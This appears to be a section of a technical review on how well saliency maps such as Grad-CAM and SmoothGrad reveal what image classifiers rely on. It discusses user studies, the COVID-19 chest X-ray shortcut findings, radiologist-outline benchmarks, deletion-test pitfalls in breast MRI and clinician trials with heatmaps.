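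Participants thought they were doing better than they were. After two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations at about 4 out of 5. Trust and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, so they would not have shown which method helped most. Similarly, in the study by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people with the least correct highlights said they understood how the classifier worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. For the same reason, students' preference for smoother maps, even those from less accurate networks, is doubtful evidence that such maps are useful.

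### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. If a classifier uses the background, the map can show that directly, and a viewer who expected it to use the animal can object. The results are most favourable for this task, with LIME and Grad-CAM on wolves and with plain gradients and SmoothGrad on dog breeds. To predict the classifier's answer for a kit fox, a viewer also needs to know what it responds to within the highlighted region. To catch a single error, the viewer needs to know whether the label is right, which a map highlighting the correct object doesn't show.

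Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, also argue that maps help only when they provide the information a task requires. Their experiments show that the type of image matters too. They showed people only the parts of a picture that a method had marked as important and asked what the picture showed. People found Grad-CAM's selections easy to recognise for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for single objects. The reverse was true for XRAI, another method that marks connected regions. A study that uses only one type of picture could therefore favour one method over the other.

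What people already know can affect whether they need a map and whether they can use it. People who recognise a bee-eater can reject the answer "lorikeet" without a map. Nguyen and colleagues found that how well a map located the object was almost unrelated to whether people judged the answer correctly, with correlations of at most 0.22. In the leaf task, laypeople don't know what separates the two plant families, so the maps could teach them where to look. But to reject a model for using the wrong evidence, people need to know what the right evidence is, and that is easier to know for beagles than for leaves.

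People also rely on the model's answers when they are informative. Wrong answers were enough to make participants reject a network trained on random labels, and had already led 12 of the 27 students to suspect the snow. Maps can add more when the answers look right, as when a network that relies on backgrounds is tested on its usual ones. Adebayo and colleagues caution that their participants may have relied on the answers because dog breeds are familiar, and that people might behave differently with a subject they don't know.

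Maps may even distract people from the network's answers. In the blurring task of Im and colleagues, blurring a picture didn't change the network's answer if it had found no train or bus in the original. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person with Grad-CAM maps thought instead that the network looked for streaks of similar colour.

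The participants' descriptions of how they worked are consistent with this. Of the people who saw maps only with the examples, 39% said they had compared new images with similar ones they had studied. Only 6% of those who saw maps throughout said so, and most described drawing a conclusion from each map. This could help explain why SmoothGrad users chose the better model 80.0% of the time in one group and 48.9% in the other, but with so few people the gap could also be largely due to chance.

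## What have these maps shown about medical image classifiers?

Experts can often mark the part of a medical image that a classifier should rely on, as when a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A classifier that relies on something else may miss disease when another hospital uses it. In the best-documented case, researchers used gradient-based maps to find out what their COVID-19 classifiers had learned, then tested their findings by editing the X-rays.

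### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to see what they would learn. The positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital.

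The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on Spanish images and poorly on the other collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in simpler models. It also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with clear lungs were not the cause.

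They then computed maps with *Expected Gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that uses many baselines instead of one:

attribution of a pixel = average of [(its value − its value in a baseline image) × derivative at a random point between the two images]

The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. Suppose most of them have a white letter (pixel value 1) in one corner, and the letter lowers the COVID-19 score, whose derivative there is −4. An X-ray with a black corner (pixel value 0) then gets an attribution of (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4 at that pixel. A black baseline would give the same pixel an attribution of 0. Expected Gradients can therefore mark a place where something is missing, which plain gradients often fail to do.

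The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. Other bright areas included arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues justify their choice of method partly by saying that path-based methods are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. That is too strong, since integrated gradients gave x2 nothing in the min(x1, x2) example, although the result depends on it. The maps therefore needed independent confirmation, and the researchers obtained it by moving pieces of the X-rays. They compared each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size:

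| Edit | Change in the log odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the marker from a negative one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray given the marker from a positive one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

Adding 13.85 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that a marker can dominate a prediction but don't show how often this happens.

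The researchers also tested the classifiers without saliency maps, by training two image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed how opaque the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also altered the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images. Because the generators made these changes together, the test doesn't show which ones mattered, but it identified the same possible cues as the maps.

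The test at other hospitals first exposed the problem, and the maps helped to explain it. They may not have been essential for finding the markers, because an earlier study had already found that pneumonia classifiers could use text on X-rays, and averaging all the images from each source reveals the different markers and borders. The maps contributed more to the finding about shoulders. They highlighted the shoulders in positive X-rays but not in negative ones, which led the researchers to guess that the networks were responding to shoulders in the top corners.

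Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images. A classifier that used such information could keep some of its accuracy at another hospital without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This follows if half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals and shortcuts explain some of the rest, but they didn't measure how much of the rest shortcuts explain.

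Some differences between sources have no particular location in the image, so a map cannot mark them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positive from negative X-rays. Either one was enough in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

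### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Researchers have also measured how well maps find the content a classifier should use. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. The methods included Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, but not plain gradients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how closely experts agree.

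The researchers measured overlap (shared area divided by total area) and hit rate. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of a map, or the single point a radiologist chose as most representative, lies inside the reference outline. A map can score poorly on overlap and still count as a hit. For example, one map of fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078 with the reference, but its brightest point lay inside the outline.

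Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM did better on large findings than on small, elongated or irregular ones, which is unsurprising because each cell of its coarse grid covers a square more than 140 pixels wide on a typical X-ray.

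The radiologists also had an advantage, because the researchers told them which findings were present. They didn't agree perfectly among themselves, and their best average overlap with the reference was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than theirs.

Plain gradients do appear in Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods on X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and on others with boxes around pneumonia. They compared each map with a crude alternative, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images. This average is the same for every patient and uses no classifier. The table gives their verdicts on the two gradient methods:

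| Test | Plain gradient, pneumothorax | Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | Plain gradient, pneumonia | Grad-CAM, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the finding better than the average outline | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Changes enough when all weights are random | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stays similar when the same design is retrained | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Stays similar in a network of another design | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

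Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions, located the findings better than the average outline did. On pneumothorax it scored 0.224, on a scale where 1 means every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside. The average outline scored 0.142, and a network trained on outlines scored 0.404. A hospital that wants to locate a finding should therefore use a network trained to do so, as Arun and colleagues recommend, but its output doesn't show what a separate classifier used.

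Plain gradients' failure on the random-weight test for pneumothorax is less serious than it looks, because the test is strict for a noisy method. To pass, a map from the random network had to resemble the original map less than maps of two different patients resemble each other, and a noisy method's maps of different patients have little in common anyway. In the location test, plain gradients from the trained network did significantly better than those from the random one for both diseases, so they did depend on what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation passed the random-weight test on both sets of X-rays, although it failed a similar test on X-rays of children.

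A method that ignored the network entirely would get a perfect score on the tests of similarity after retraining, because it would give the same map every time. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, with an SSIM of 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia, but XRAI failed the random-weight test on both. Retrained networks may also rely on different evidence, in which case accurate maps would differ too.

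Low repeatability is still a problem for anyone who has only one network to inspect. SmoothGrad maps from two networks of the same design had an SSIM of 0.18 on pneumothorax and 0.27 on pneumonia. In the hospital-tag experiments, maps from a faulty and a normal network typically scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The comparison is rough because the images and scaling differ, but it suggests that an odd-looking map may reflect only a different random start. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* also found weak agreement among networks that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs. For two of its four network designs, the median correlations between maps from retrained networks were generally between 0 and 0.25.

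### A poor map, or a model that uses other evidence?

When a map misses the expert's outline, either the map is wrong about the model or the model is using something outside the outline. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't separate these explanations. Their networks recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a thin tube. But the researchers had told the radiologists not to outline the wires and stickers of heart monitors, and a network could easily learn that patients with monitor wires tend to have tubes. A faithful map would then mark the wires and be counted as a miss.

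Arun and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray is strong evidence of the diagnosis, and much of it may lie outside the outline. Someone who sees a bright tube in the map can find out what it means by editing the X-ray:

| Effect of removing the tube | Effect of removing the visible signs of collapse | Likely explanation |
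|---|---|---|
| Probability falls | No change | The map is right, and the model relies on the tube |
| No change | Probability falls | The map is wrong, and the model relies on the lung |
| Probability falls | Probability falls | The model needs both, and the map shows only part of the evidence |
| No change | No change | Either is enough alone, or the model uses something else |

Removing both at once would help resolve the last case. Each edit also needs a control, such as the random patches in the COVID-19 study. Hospitals can also check the result on unedited X-rays by measuring how often the model detects a collapsed lung before anyone has inserted a tube, which is when a doctor most needs the diagnosis.

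### When the faithfulness test misleads

The result of such an edit depends on what replaces the removed content. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters in breast MRI. Their network, a vision transformer, sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing the highest-ranked patches first. A lower score means a better map. The study tested Grad-CAM and several methods based on attention weights, but no plain gradients. Gradient attention rollout, in the table, combines attention weights from all the layers with gradients:

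| Removed patches replaced by | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value far darker than any in the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| A value far brighter than any in the scans | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (the network skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

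When the patches are filled with the extremely dark value, Grad-CAM looks hardly better than a random order and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than one. When the network skips the patches, both are clearly better than random. The results probably differ because the dark patches are so unlike a real scan that they ruin the prediction wherever they are. A developer who ran only the dark-patch test could reject a useful map, or conclude that a useless one was as good as any other.

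Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but their figures support this less strongly. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout lead in every row, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The choice of replacement mostly affects whether the test distinguishes good maps from bad ones. Skipping patches seems the best option, but it works only for networks that process an image as separate patches.

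A fair comparison also has to account for class, because a Grad-CAM map for "malignant" explains one answer, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every answer. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of a random order. Much of its advantage therefore came from being specific to one class.

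On the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely. A doctor who judged the maps by whether they marked the lesion would have had little reason to prefer one. Developers still judge maps this way. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, where a shortcut is easiest to overlook. Nine of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts, and editing the images in those places would be most informative.

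### Do maps help clinicians notice wrong advice?

Trials with clinicians have not yet clearly shown that maps help them catch a classifier's mistakes. Clinicians need that help because wrong advice can be very persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't test heatmaps, which might not have helped, because a map can mark the right lump even when the suggested category is wrong.

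The most relevant evidence comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study in which clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw which areas of the face had influenced it. When the prediction was wrong, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 among those who saw the areas and 0.056 among those who didn't. A larger drop is desirable here, but the uncertainty was large. Accuracy followed similar trends in both groups, and wrong predictions led some participants to abandon a correct answer.

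SmoothGrad, the method closest to plain gradients in these trials, added almost nothing to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons beyond what the AI's prediction had added. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, reports that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and the maps. About 31% of the decisions they changed because of the explanations were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. The review also found that clinicians, including 97 who saw Grad-CAM maps, generally rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. As in the earlier studies of laypeople and graduates, such ratings are a poor guide to whether the maps improve decisions.

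Two trials had better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's, so the gain may not carry over to a gradient map alone. The average also combines cases where the AI's advice was correct with cases where it was wrong, so explanations could raise it just by persuading doctors to accept more of the correct advice.

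Grad-CAM did even better in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they were seeing each image for the second time, which could have helped by itself. The heatmap's brightest point also marked the tumour correctly 91% of the time, so a radiologist could do well by looking there. The gain is therefore little evidence of what would happen on a scan the classifier got wrong.
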